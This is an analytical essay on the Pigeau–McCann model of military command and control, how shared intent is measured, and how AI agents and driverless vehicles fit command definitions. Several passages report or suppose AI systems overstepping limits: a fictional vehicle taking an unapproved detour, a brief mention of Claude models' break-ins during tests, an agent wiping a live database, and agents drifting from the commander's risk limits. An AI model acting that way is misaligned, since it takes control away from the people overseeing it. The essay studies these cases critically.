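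In their chapter of Stouffer and Farley's collection, Bryant, Blais and Baranski of the Toronto laboratory point out that nobody has shown that the layers' influence increases so steadily with depth. The layers also shape one another, since a culture creates its army, whose members gradually change the culture. The iceberg is therefore useful for finding where a misunderstanding might lie, but not for predicting whether a captain will follow training or conscience when the two conflict.

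### How people come to share it

Pigeau and McCann describe four ways of sharing intent, which they adapted from the organizational theorist Ikujiro Nonaka's account of how people create knowledge.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | People exchange explicit intent | The captain asks whether "open" includes the hours of darkness, and the colonel answers |
| Socialization | People absorb each other's implicit intent | The captain serves with the colonel for a year and sees which risks the colonel refuses to take |
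| Internalization | Explicit intent becomes implicit | After many orders to avoid damaging crops, the captain does so without an order |
| Externalization | Someone puts implicit intent into words | The colonel can't define an acceptable risk, so tells the story of a convoy that rightly turned back |

Dialogue can take minutes, but socialization needs long and consistent contact, which a commander who takes over a newly assembled coalition has little time for. According to Day, such a commander has to spell out more of the intent or rely on the units that already share it.

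By 2006, Pigeau and McCann had decided that dialogue and socialization were necessary but not enough. Subordinates also need reasoning ability and commitment comparable to their commander's. A captain who knows what the colonel values may still fail to think of using mules, and because interpreting an order takes effort, a reluctant captain can do only what it literally says. Pigeau and McCann admit that they assert the importance of knowledge, reasoning and commitment "without empirical justification".

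Perfect common intent would require a unit made up of clones of its commander. Pigeau and McCann consider this undesirable as well as impossible, because people who think alike tend to overlook alternatives. The clones would coordinate well, but none of them would think of an option the commander had missed.

### How much a commander has to spell out

The balance between explicit and implicit intent depends on how centralized a force is. Day's example is NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. During the Cold War it developed detailed chains of command and checklists for responding to a Soviet attack, so its members could react quickly without having to infer anyone's intent. On 11 September 2001 it faced hijacked airliners, a threat from an unexpected direction. Day believes a decentralized organization is better suited to such a situation, because people at lower levels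 can act on what they see and on the implicit intent they share.

Pigeau and McCann suppose that the best arrangement lies somewhere between the extremes, but they don't say where. They criticize the theory of network-enabled operations, which holds that people will organize themselves if a network gives them all the same accurate information. Captains who can all see the landslide on a shared map may still disagree about what would be an acceptable way round it, or lack the ability or commitment to find one.

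Agreement about what is acceptable makes freedom safer, because it limits what subordinates will try. In the 2006 chapter, every possible solution is a point in a space with three axes, running from legal to illegal, professional to unprofessional, and ethical to unethical. If each axis independently excluded half the solutions, one eighth would remain:

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

If three tests each independently ruled out half the solutions, a captain with 64 ideas for moving the aid would have 8 left to consider. Pigeau and McCann expect the real fraction to be smaller, because they think more than half of all solutions fail each test. But the tests also overlap, which tends to increase the number left. For example, seizing the villagers' mules at gunpoint fails all three tests, so the second and third exclude nothing new.

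The colonel's intent has to lie within the acceptable region too, preferably well inside it. An order to clear the road "at any cost" is close to the edge of that region, and a subordinate who misreads it slightly may do something that neither the army nor the public would tolerate.

Commanders seem to put less effort into making their intent clear as an operation goes on. Pigeau and McCann describe a study in which Peder Beausang interviewed 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders with coalition experience. He asked them to graph the effort they had put into this over a twelve-month operation. Most drew a high level for the first four to six months and a marked fall towards the end, though some added a later surge.

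Pigeau and McCann infer from this that the commanders became confident their subordinates understood the unstated part of their intent. That is plausible, but the work may also have become routine, leaving less to explain. The graphs show how the commanders remembered their effort, and nobody checked whether the subordinates' understanding had improved.

### Attempts to measure shared intent

The claim that common intent improves C2 is difficult to test. Bryant and colleagues observe that the theory risks the same fault its creators found in NATO's glossary. If C2 consists of establishing common intent, the claim could be true by definition. To test it, researchers need to measure common intent separately from the success it is supposed to produce.

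Few researchers have tried to measure common intent. In another chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book, Keith Stewart reviews eight studies, one of which only proposes a method and another of which describes a training tool. The other six include Shattuck's experiment with company commanders, who had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Longer service did not seem to help them match their commanders' intent. This result counts against a theory that relies on socialization, but 16 officers are too few to settle the matter.

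Peter Murphy gave short scenarios to an Australian brigade commander and the subordinate battle group commanders during an army experiment in 2000. Each officer ranked four possible reactions by how well they fitted the brigade commander's intent. The sample was too small for formal analysis, but on one scenario three subordinates largely agreed with one another and disagreed with the brigade commander. Measuring only the subordinates' agreement with one another would have missed this disagreement.

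Andrew Leggatt ran the largest of the tests Stewart describes in detail, with more than 100 participants in a multinational headquarters spread over several countries. On each of four days, participants judged six statements about the commander's intent true or false and rated their confidence. Leggatt analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to answer "true". Its usual measure of that ability is

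d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. As an invented example, imagine two teams that each recognize 84 per cent of the true statements. If one wrongly accepts 16 per cent of the false statements, its d′ is about 2. If the other accepts 50 per cent of them, its d′ is about 1, although both know equally well what the commander asked for.

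Leggatt found a difference of this kind. Teams close to the commander in the organization did better than the rest because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart suggests this is because orders describe what a commander wants, so recognizing what the commander does not want may depend more on implicit intent. Participants in the non-English-speaking countries scored lower than the others but were just as confident, so they may not have realized what they had failed to understand.

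Philip Farrell, using data from the same experiment, reported that participants judged about 70 per cent of the statements correctly. Guessing alone would give about 50 per cent. If participants knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about 40 per cent, since 40 + ½ × 60 = 70. The general view was also that the statements hadn't probed implicit intent enough.

In a later experiment, Farrell compared a single-site headquarters with a distributed one over three weeks. Observers rated how well each understood the commander's orders and guidance. Understanding generally improved in both, and the single-site headquarters scored higher at five of six measurements. To assess implicit intent, Farrell asked participants how consistent other groups' actions were with their own and with the commander's intent. This method assumes that common intent produces consistent action, the claim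 that most needs testing.

Better equipment does not always improve understanding. In a joint American and Singaporean experiment, Jeffrey Thomas and colleagues gave some command teams basic tools and others more sophisticated ones that let them exchange information more fully. They expected the teams with the sophisticated tools to be better at telling true statements from false ones, but the teams with basic tools did better.

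These studies show that researchers can detect differences in how well people understand a commander. As Stewart describes them, none tested whether units with more common intent accomplished more. Stewart also notes that nobody had validated a standard measure, so no one could say how much common intent is enough.

### When the subordinate is a robot

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) put a machine in the subordinate's place. As in mission command, the commander gives the machine a purpose and some limits, and the machine works out the method. This is looser than the directives in Devitt's earlier paper, which has the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command*.

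The paper illustrates this with a fictional medical evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft can't reach the unit, and the commander decides to send the casualty to a field hospital on a driverless ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered track and tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed. If a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

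Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, adding 2 or 3 per cent to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it, and the casualty reaches the hospital.

### Stating a goal

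Software needs the commander's order in a form it can process. In a simple version, the vehicle would choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, provided that

travel time ≤ 1.05 × planned time

For a planned journey of 60 minutes, the limit is 63 minutes and the detour takes 64 minutes and 12 seconds. Once the tree has fallen, no suitable route is within the limit, so the formula has no solution. The commander never said whether the vehicle should then wait for contact, turn back or exceed the limit by 72 seconds.

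The order is also ambiguous, which a human driver might notice. It requires a notification above 5 per cent but does not expressly forbid the vehicle from continuing. The word "recommendation" suggests that the commander expected to make the decision, and the paper describes the detour as "originally unapproved".

*Synthesized Command & Control* also proposes a framework that embeds the commander's intent, operational constraints and rules of governance in AI systems beforehand, so that they apply continuously. Breaking Defense (2026) carries the same proposal. It objects to systems that stop at a crucial point and offer a person a narrow set of options, because stopping slows the machine and the options it offers frame the person's choice.

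This is a good reason to give software fuller instructions, but whatever a commander writes into them becomes explicit intent. What the commander didn't write, often because it never came to mind, remains implicit. A list of prohibitions can't supply it because, as Pigeau and McCann point out, unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones.

### Inferring the limits nobody stated

A commander can leave things out of an order to a captain because the captain will fill them in. To fill them in, the vehicle's software would have to infer why the commander set the limit at 5 per cent. If the limit was meant to protect the casualty, and the casualty is stable, an extra 72 seconds hardly matters. But if the commander timed the journey to finish before friendly artillery began firing across the valley, the detour could kill the casualty, and the vehicle should have waited.

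This problem is easy to miss in the story because the vehicle guessed correctly. Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker of which principles of mission command can apply to machines. Bunker had answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. They change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for shared understanding and disciplined initiative. But the story is invented, and the paper contains no experiment. The story can show that their idea is coherent, but it is not evidence that a real vehicle would interpret an order correctly.

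In the story, the vehicle takes more freedom when its message doesn't get through, much as a good lieutenant would. But an enemy could then trigger this by jamming the radio. The commander could avoid this by stating in the order what the vehicle should do if it loses contact, with different instructions for a 7 per cent detour and a 70 per cent one.

Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they may have something like the cultural layer of implicit intent. Doctrine manuals could supply part of the military layer. The models would know much less about a particular colonel unless someone gave them records of the colonel's earlier decisions. Knowledge alone is also not enough for common intent, as the Claude models' break-ins during Anthropic's tests showed.

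Pigeau and McCann's chapter includes a table for diagnosing human teams that fits this case well. According to the table, subordinates who reason well and are highly committed, but share little knowledge with their commander, should get good results if they share the principles of acceptable conduct, but risk unacceptable solutions if they don't. Similarly, better reasoning could make a machine more dangerous where its limits are wrong, because it would find more ways to reach the goal.

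Hepworth and colleagues report that research on shared understanding between people and robots has measured only the human side, by asking people whether they understand the machine. Researchers have not agreed on what it would mean for the machine to understand people. Leggatt's method offers a modest start. A commander could write true and false statements about an order, some based on its wording and others on what it left out, and ask both officers and software which are true. The answers to the false statements would be the most informative.

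A high score would not be enough to trust the software with a casualty. Stewart notes that a person can understand the intent and fail to find a good course of action, or happen on a good one without understanding the intent. The software would therefore have to be tested on dealing with the fallen tree as well as on answering questions about it.

### Holding a commitment

In the vignette, the vehicle repeats its mission back to the commander before leaving, as a soldier would. This confirms that the vehicle received the words of the order. When a soldier does it, the commander also learns that the soldier has accepted the task in front of others and will have to face them afterwards.

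Pigeau and McCann treat commitment as the energy behind coordinated action, and commanders have to build it through leadership. Software doesn't have to be motivated, but its persistence depends on its instructions and training. If an enemy changed its destination, the vehicle might head for the new one just as persistently, while a medic who received a forged order to abandon the casualty would have their own reasons to question it.

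Hepworth and colleagues agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply to machines, because a vehicle can't trust its commander. But they think the commander's confidence in the machine can be enough, provided that the machine is reliable and people oversee it. That seems reasonable for a fixed route and a tested vehicle, since commanders already rely on radios and trucks, which can't be loyal.

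People may nevertheless see loyalty where there is none. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of a driverless supply vehicle that keeps following one platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training has made it favour a familiar radio beacon. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant and start treating it like the platoon's dog. The mistake is harmless until the platoon comes under fire and the soldiers count on the vehicle to come back for someone who isn't carrying the beacon.

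## How armed forces and researchers have used the model

In 2018 the Canadian Army adopted Pigeau and McCann's definition of command in its doctrine manual *Command*, but kept the NATO definition that the two scientists had tried to replace. The manual lists four of their papers among its sources. It first defines command as authority, in NATO's words, and then adds that commanders exercise it "through the creative expression of the human will". It likewise gives NATO's definition of control first, then the structures and processes.

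| Term | Pigeau and McCann (2002) | Canadian Army (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The creative expression of human will | Legal authority, which commanders exercise through creativity and will |
| Control | Structures and processes that command devises | A commander's authority over part of what others do, and also structures and processes |
| Responsibility | How far a person accepts legal and moral liability | Something a job, role or law requires a person to do |

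Colonel Chris Little points out in his Canadian Forces College paper, *Mason Crabbe*, that definitions of command based on authority give allied commanders a common baseline for transferring forces. The Army's definition keeps this baseline and adds creativity and will, which an instructor could look for in a student commander.

But the Army leaves out the model's most controversial idea, that anyone can command. Under the model, even a sentry with no command authority can command by using creativity and will to work out what to do about an unfamiliar truck. Where Pigeau and McCann wrote only "human will", a highlighted Army summary that cites their 2002 article describes command as the creativity and will "of the commander".

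The change to the definition of responsibility matters more. Under the Army's definition, an officer has a responsibility as soon as the job requires it, whether or not the officer accepts it. The manual's terms therefore can't describe what the CAR model calls dangerous command, in which an officer has great authority but doesn't accept responsibility.

The Army also disagrees with Pigeau and McCann about what control does. Its writers say that control increases agility by imposing some order, whereas Pigeau and McCann warned that control restricts flexibility once a force adopts it. The same procedure can do both. For example, a standard radio report lets the captain redirect convoys quickly, but it may have no place for news about mules.

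### British and Australian wording

The UK Ministry of Defence kept NATO's separate definitions of "command" and "control" but looked for a new description of the two together. Its concept note *Future of Command and Control* (2017), since withdrawn, warned that the traditional terms may encourage a rigid hierarchy and underplay collaboration. The ministry described command and control capability as an adaptive "socio-technical system" that designs and executes joint operations. In such a system, people and technology work together and affect each other.

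The ministry's example is Task Force Helmand, which served in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. Its official structure did not respond well enough to a complex situation, and an informal network that grew up beside it did better. In British terms, part of the system adapted. In the Canadian model, the people who built the network were commanding, and the network was a new control structure. The Canadian description focuses on who took the initiative, while the British one focuses on the conditions that let a new arrangement emerge.

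In *The Anatomy of Command and Control* (2023), Gordon Niven, a scientist at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, objected to the 2017 definition because it includes executing the action, which makes it closer to a definition of a whole operation. Anyone using it to judge a headquarters would also have to count the performance of the units that carried out its orders. For example, a headquarters that planned a bombardment well would score lower if the shells were duds.

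Niven's alternative came from a workshop with people from three British defence organizations, who discussed why C2 exists rather than what it is or who does it. They concluded that it exists to ensure that collective action is purposeful, coherent and effective, "through the design, maintenance and regulation of operations". Niven compares C2 to the central nervous system, which regulates what a body does but needs eyes to see and arms to act. Sensors and fighting units are therefore outside the C2 system, though it can't work without them.

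Niven's boundary classifies some of a commander's work differently from the Canadian model. A commander who meets village leaders to win their support is acting directly on the surroundings, so Niven doesn't count the meeting as C2. Pigeau and McCann would call it commanding if the commander found a new way to further the mission. Niven's boundary makes it easier to assess a headquarters separately from its troops, but it leaves out some of what commanders considered important when Pigeau and McCann interviewed them.

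Niven doesn't entirely solve the problem of the dud shells. If the purpose of C2 is to *ensure* effective action, a headquarters whose bombardment fails has not achieved that purpose, however good its plan. "Improve the chance of" would have been safer than "ensure". Niven revised the model after reviews by military and civilian experts and after observing a headquarters exercise. Some reviewers still thought it lacked rigour, because users may interpret each function to suit their own case.

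In its September 2025 concept note, the UK Ministry of Defence again quotes NATO's definitions and describes C2 capability as an adaptive socio-technical system, but it no longer includes execution in that description. Instead, the stated aim is for C2 to enable the force to design and execute operations. This partly meets Niven's objection, because a headquarters can help a force to act without being responsible for every shell the force fires.

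The ministry also admits that a commander may have little or no control, in NATO's sense, over partners outside defence. Suppose a charity sends its own trucks up the captain's road. The captain has no authority over the drivers, but can agree a timetable with the charity. Unlike NATO's definition of control, Pigeau and McCann's covers the timetable, because the timetable is a process devised to reduce the risk of a collision or an ambush. The Canadian definition suits this problem well, but the British note instead deals with it by listing degrees of cooperation, from coexistence to a formal coalition.

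Some British officials wanted to replace the term "command and control". *If not command and control, then what?* (Hansson, Vickers and McEvoy, 2024) proposed "Operations Coordination Approach". The ministry kept the existing term in the 2025 note.

The new definition has led to few other changes. Peter Houghton, a colleague of Niven's at the laboratory, supports the 2017 idea of developing C2 as a capability, and explains in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The concept of C2 as a capability* (2024) why tangible changes are rare. He recalls a workshop in the late 1990s at which the head of defence procurement accepted responsibility only for delivering equipment. The organizations in charge of command, control, computers and communications then concentrated on the computers and communications. Other people were responsible for training, doctrine and organization, and nobody below a very senior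 level had the authority to make all of it fit together.

Pigeau and McCann had found a similar preoccupation with technology in 1993. Houghton adds that buying better equipment can't solve the problem because much of C2 emerges when people use it, as they work around whatever the designers failed to foresee. He therefore wants designers to leave some options open, but warns that too much freedom may lead people to cross legal and ethical boundaries. This is close to the Canadian dilemma of encouraging creative command while restraining it, and neither Houghton nor the Canadians say where the balance lies.

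The Canadian Armed Forces now use language much like that of the British. Their *Pan-Domain Command & Control (PDC2) Concept Paper* describes C2 across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace as a capability with five components: people, process, structures, data and technology. Their *Adapting to a changing world* (2025) reports that the paper took a year to develop and drew comments from 480 reviewers. In the Canadian model, people devise the other four components. Listing all five together is useful for planning a budget but doesn't show this dependence.

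Australia's proposed definitions look closer to the model. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* (2019), written for the period after 2035, defines command as lawful authority to determine what subordinate forces should achieve, and control as coordinating forces to achieve it. Under this concept, machines cannot command, because command requires accountability and creative thinking, but either people or machines may control.

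The likeness is partly misleading, because Australian commanders decide what to achieve and controllers decide how. When the captain thinks of moving the aid by mule, the colonel has already decided what to achieve, so the captain's idea is control in Australian terms, whereas Pigeau and McCann would call it command. An Australian force could therefore let a machine devise the mule plan without breaking its rule that only humans command.

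### Canadian command after the Cold War

Researchers have also used the model to analyse armed forces. Sharpe and English examined how the Canadian Forces had changed their command arrangements since the Cold War, whether the changes had worked, and what principles should guide future changes. They used official documents, published research, interviews, discussions with officers who took part in the reorganizations and, to a limited extent, their own experience.

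Sharpe and English found that national headquarters in Ottawa had gathered authority while field commanders still had to answer for the results. Two senior officers had complained about this in 1974, soon after the headquarters took its new form, writing that "accountability follows the chain of command and authority is distributed throughout the staff". By 2001 some battalion commanders said they would advise others not to accept command. Sharpe and English thought this imbalance between authority and accountability was the main reason many people below the rank of colonel had lost confidence in their superiors.

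Commanders in the field also centralized decisions. In May 2001, after two vehicles hit mines on a road that Canadian mine clearers had checked by eye, the commander of Canada's mission in the Horn of Africa insisted on approving every patrol route personally. He admitted that the accidents had been "very bad luck". His decision may have reassured people at home, but it stopped patrol leaders from settling routes themselves without giving them a new way to detect mines.

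Sharpe and English reached their diagnosis mostly without the model, which they introduce only in the fourth part of their study, when summarizing a paper by Pigeau and McCann. The problems they describe look like ineffectual command, meaning responsibility without enough authority. But their evidence also concerns accountability, which superiors can impose, while responsibility in the CAR model depends on what a person accepts. A battalion commander who advises others to refuse the job may already be accepting less responsibility.

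Sharpe and English recommend that the Canadian Forces adopt the model as their theoretical base. They call it one of the leading empirically based models, although Pigeau and McCann wrote in 2002 that they had only begun to collect data. Sharpe and English also recommend evaluating their own principles for reform against the model and evidence from fields such as military history. One of those principles, that effective command requires a balance between competency, authority and responsibility, comes from the model, so checking it against the model can't show that it is wrong.

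The study was not designed to look for units that did well despite a mismatch between authority and responsibility, or badly without one. Such units could have counted as evidence against the model. English was also not a detached judge, having written a paper with Pigeau and McCann in 2002 on using their framework to analyse command problems.

### Rating headquarters by CAR

Little asked whether the Canadian Forces had the right headquarters to run operations, and whether a single central one would do better. Vice-Admiral Lynn Mason and Lieutenant-General Raymond Crabbe had compared the two arrangements on ten factors in 2000, and each arrangement did better on five. They recommended against the central headquarters as studied, mainly because it neglected raising and training forces, but suggested developing a version that would address this.

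Little wrote his paper to meet a course requirement at the Canadian Forces College. He drew on official manuals, an internal analysis of lessons from past operations, interviews, and an informal poll of more than twenty officers. He then rated the headquarters himself.

| Headquarters | Competency | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, army and air force headquarters | High within one service, low for joint operations | Moderate | Moderate |
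| Joint Operations Group, which deploys to run missions | Moderate | Low | High |
| Deputy chief's staff in Ottawa, on strategy | Moderate | High | High |
| Deputy chief's staff in Ottawa, on running operations | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Little's clearest verdict was on the Joint Operations Group, which he placed in the ineffectual quadrant. The group had to be ready to lead large and complex missions, but Ottawa decided each time whether to give it one. He rated the whole structure's effectiveness as low in the body of his paper and moderate in the conclusion. He thought a modified version of the central headquarters could reach the highest level of balanced command.

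Unlike a single score for effectiveness, the ratings help separate problems that need different remedies. The Joint Operations Group needed more authority, which Ottawa could have given it by order. The service headquarters needed experience of working with the other services, which takes years to build.

But Little had to change the model to apply it to organizations. He redefined physical competency as a headquarters' resources and dropped emotional competency. He largely set aside personal authority and intrinsic responsibility because they depend on personalities, though Pigeau and McCann consider intrinsic responsibility the most fundamental part of command capability. He also gave the Joint Operations Group a high score for the responsibility others had assigned to it, without asking whether its officers accepted that responsibility.

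The comparison also favoured the proposal. Little judged the existing headquarters partly on their record, which included a squadron that arrived overseas before anyone had agreed on its mission. The proposed central headquarters existed only on paper, so it had no failures to count. Complaints about performance also went into the competency ratings, so the ratings can't explain the performance. The method could not have shown that a balanced headquarters does no better than an unbalanced one.

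### Adoption, description and prediction

The Canadian Army's manual is good evidence that the model influenced doctrine. It does little to show that the model is right, because armies choose definitions partly so that they can work with allies, and Sharpe and English recommended this model partly for being Canadian and suiting the culture of the Canadian Forces.

The model's usefulness for describing cases is better supported. With the model, Little could distinguish a lack of authority from a lack of competency, and its definition of control covers agreements with partners that NATO's definition leaves out. But most people who have applied the model had some connection with its origins. Little, O'Reilly, Day and Bailey all wrote their papers as students at a staff college in the same city as Pigeau and McCann's laboratory. Little was also the only person who rated his headquarters. The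 evidence would be more convincing if officers from another country scored the headquarters separately and largely agreed.

Researchers have barely tested the model's predictions. Neither of the Canadian case studies made a prediction that could have proved wrong, and the experiments on shared intent measured how well people understood a commander, not whether they accomplished more.

Researchers could test the disagreement about agility by giving two groups of similar headquarters the same aid mission, adding extra reporting and approval procedures in one group, and then blocking the road in both. If control restricts flexibility, the group with more procedures should take longer to find another route. If it finds one sooner, that would support the Army's view. Pigeau and McCann could still reply that the extra procedures had enabled command, so they would have to say before the test how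 much control they considered too much.

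## Which command and control tasks machines now perform

Canadian officers used the model to judge headquarters staffed by people. Analysts in the United States have since proposed giving much of a headquarters' work to software. Their slogan, "human command and machine control," resembles the model's distinction between command as human will and control as structures and processes.

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) sets out the proposal in detail. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, sponsored the study. Mosaic warfare is DARPA's idea of replacing some large units with many small, cheap ones that a commander can combine in different ways. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. An enemy would have more trouble predicting what such a force would do, but the force's own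 commander would have more units to manage, and a junior officer cut off from headquarters would have no planning staff to help.

Clark, Patt and Schramm (2019) argued that American defence leaders were focusing on artificial intelligence without considering how it could change the way forces fight. In 2020, they proposed that people provide flexibility and creative insight while machines provide speed and scale.

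### From a task to a plan

If the captain had such a system after the landslide, the captain would enter a task, such as getting the aid past the slide by Thursday, along with the acceptable risk and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software would list a manageable number of units within radio contact, and the captain would choose which ones it could use. It would then request a bid from each, with the unit's position, equipment and condition, much as a ride-hailing app finds a driver.

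After simulating different combinations, the software would return one or more courses of action, each specifying units, tactics and movements. The captain could approve one, or change the task and try again. Human staff would send the orders at first, but the software might do so later.

Software suits this job because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of units. A force of n units can form 2ⁿ − 1 different groups, so 8 units can form 255 groups and 20 units can form 1,048,575, before anyone considers tactics. Clark and colleagues expected software to search the combinations exhaustively and sometimes find an approach that human staff would not normally consider. If the captain releases only 8 of the 20 units, more than 99.9 per cent of the groups are ruled out before the software starts.

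Pigeau and McCann's 2002 table of commanding and controlling acts can be used to sort these steps.

| Step | Who performs it | Kind of act in the 2002 table |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task and the acceptable risk | Captain | Commanding: setting the conditions for action |
| List the units in radio contact | Software | Controlling: keeping watch |
| Choose which units the software may use | Captain | Commanding: setting the conditions for action |
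| Collect bids | Software | Controlling: carrying out a procedure |
| Build courses of action | Software | Commanding: creating a new process |
| Approve one of them | Captain | Commanding: starting a process |
| Send out the orders | Staff, and later software | Controlling: carrying out a procedure |
| Divide the force into new groups when jamming cuts its links | Software | Controlling if an existing plan covers the change, commanding if not |

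Most of the steps fit the slogan, but building courses of action does not. Pigeau and McCann list plans among the things that commanding creates, so under their table the software's main job is commanding. Clark and colleagues call this job control because, for them, the software would go beyond its role only if it decided which tasks to do, wrote its own task orders and approved the resulting plan.

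Approving a plan may also not always count as commanding. Pigeau and McCann hold that a platoon commander who relays an order unchanged is only controlling. A captain who passes on the software's plan without considering it is doing much the same. Players in Clark and colleagues' three wargames tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics without much question, although they were using a simplified stand-in for software that did not yet exist. Once the captain has set the task and chosen the units, a plan could therefore go from software to soldiers without anyone commanding in Pigeau and McCann's 2002 sense.

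A different interface could give people more of the creative work. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes a future in which US Army staff plan with software that continuously generates and adjusts courses of action. Staff could tell it to approach from the opposite direction, or to keep aircraft between 800 and 1,000 metres above mountains, and would then make the final choice. An officer who changes a plan this way is clearly commanding, though the result is partly the software's work. The table classifies each act separately and has no entry for a plan that a person and a program wrote together.

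### Agent Network

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, announced a system of this general kind on 25 June 2026. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The system builds on Palantir's command and control software and on a newer company, Lumbra, for technology to coordinate the agents. The office in charge was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its mission and programmes stayed the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

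The department promises in its announcement that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In the 2002 table's terms, scanning is controlling because it monitors systems that are already running. The department lets only people order a strike, which is commanding because it starts an action.

Turning what the agents find into options is harder to classify as command or control. Some options need little invention. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *DAF battle network as lethal as ever says C3BM leader* describes a US Air Force event to design AI services for "match effectors", the job of finding the best available weapon for an already identified target. Ranking the available weapons by fixed criteria is carrying out a procedure. But MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that Agent Network will also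 support operational planning. An agent that works out a new sequence of movements and strikes has created a process, even if a commander later rejects it.

The promise about targets therefore covers only some of the acts that Pigeau and McCann counted as commanding. The department could keep that promise even if agents created and modified most of the plans.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) discusses Agent Network and gives a hypothetical example of planning agents. In the example, a system receives a campaign objective and stores its earlier plans. When the enemy moves or the weather changes, it shifts its priorities without new instructions. It also assigns supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering to separate agents and combines their results. Under the 2002 table, the system is commanding both when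 it creates this small organization and when it modifies its own planning process.

A machine assigned to keep watch can also change how a force gathers information. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a commander asking an agent to work out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. If the camera images are unclear, the agent can direct another sensor at the trucks without going back to the operator. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using such agents, so the example shows what the technology allows rather than what is now routine.

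The table counts such a change as an adjustment, and therefore as controlling, only if an existing plan allows it. This test works for older software because its programmers had to list the adjustments in advance. An agent, however, may have only a general instruction to change its priorities as needed. If that instruction counts as an existing plan, nothing the agent does can be commanding. But the colonel gave the captain similar freedom, so by the same reasoning the captain's mule plan would not be commanding either.

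A better rule might be to count a change as an adjustment only if someone who had read the plan could have predicted it. Switching to a backup radio listed in the plan would count, but inventing a new route would not. The rule would apply equally to people and software, though it would also mean that agents often do what is classed as commanding in the table.

AI agents can stop things as well as start them. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One about a business whose agent wiped a live database (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). In a headquarters, wiping a live database would end a control structure. A rule that people must approve every strike would not prevent that.

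### When the same act is control

The slogan makes more sense under the definitions Alberts and Hayes (2006) use in *Understanding Command and Control*. For them, command means setting the intent and other initial conditions of an operation, such as who does what, under which rules and with which resources. Once the operation begins, changing the intent is still command, but changing any other condition is control.

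They illustrate the division with a heated room. Command is choosing the desired temperature, say 20 degrees, and control is choosing when to switch the heater, perhaps on at 19 degrees and off at 21. But under Pigeau and McCann's table, choosing 19 and 21 would be commanding, because it sets the conditions for starting and stopping a process.

| Act | Pigeau and McCann | Alberts and Hayes |
|---|---|---|
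| Assigning roles and rules before a mission | Commanding | Command |
| Taking a backup route that the plan lists | Controlling | Control |
| Inventing a new route during the mission | Commanding | Control |
| Changing the purpose of the mission | No entry of its own | Command |

Pigeau and McCann define command by what a mission needs, so they take the mission as given, and their table has no entry for choosing it. This is surprising, because choosing the mission is the part of command that Clark and colleagues most clearly leave to people.

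Under Alberts and Hayes's convention, software that plans a new route for the aid is controlling, as long as the aim and the limits stay the same. "Human command and machine control" then accurately describes the mosaic proposal. An armed force could adopt the slogan in this sense and give machines much of what Pigeau and McCann meant by command, while officers who had learned the Canadian definitions believed that people still did it. Hepworth and colleagues also expect people to move from control to command as robots become more autonomous, but how much work that leaves for people depends on which convention applies.

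One practical advantage of the rival convention is that no one has to decide whether a plan is creative. Richard and colleagues, who also separate command from control this way, point out that their account does not depend on who performs each function. A researcher can therefore record that software has taken over a job before anyone settles whether doctrine permits it. Pigeau and McCann assume that only humans command, which rules out half of the possible entries in advance.

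But agents can still exercise command under Alberts and Hayes's convention, because they say that intent must include a position on risk. Suppose the captain accepts a 2 per cent chance of losing a truck, and the software responds to the landslide with a faster route that carries a 5 per cent chance. If the software starts using that route without asking, it is still trying to deliver aid, but it has changed the captain's position on risk and therefore the intent, which is an act of command. Richard and colleagues warn that agents' new goals may diverge from the ones people assigned. A headquarters using this convention can check for such divergence by comparing the risks in each new plan with the limits the commander set.

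### Whether command devised it

Pigeau and McCann could reply that software that writes plans is still control because people made it. They define control as structures and processes "devised by command". Some arrangements of AI agents easily fit this definition. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a US Army task force has mapped out an entire team to protect computer networks, with agents as network analysts and in other roles. People chose the roles, as they would for a team of soldiers.

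Rules that software learns from data are less clear. Suppose a program ranks the captain's routes by a score, with lower scores being better:

score = a × hours of travel + b × past ambushes

Engineers collect records of earlier convoys, decide how to measure the program's errors, and write a procedure that repeatedly changes a and b by small amounts to reduce those errors. If training ends with a = 1 and b = 6, one past ambush counts as much as six more hours on the road, a ratio that no officer or engineer chose. A language model has billions of such numbers, and nobody can tell what most of them do by inspecting them.

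Pigeau and McCann partly allow for this, because they say that people invent control "either directly or indirectly". Engineers devised the value of b indirectly, by devising the training that produced it.

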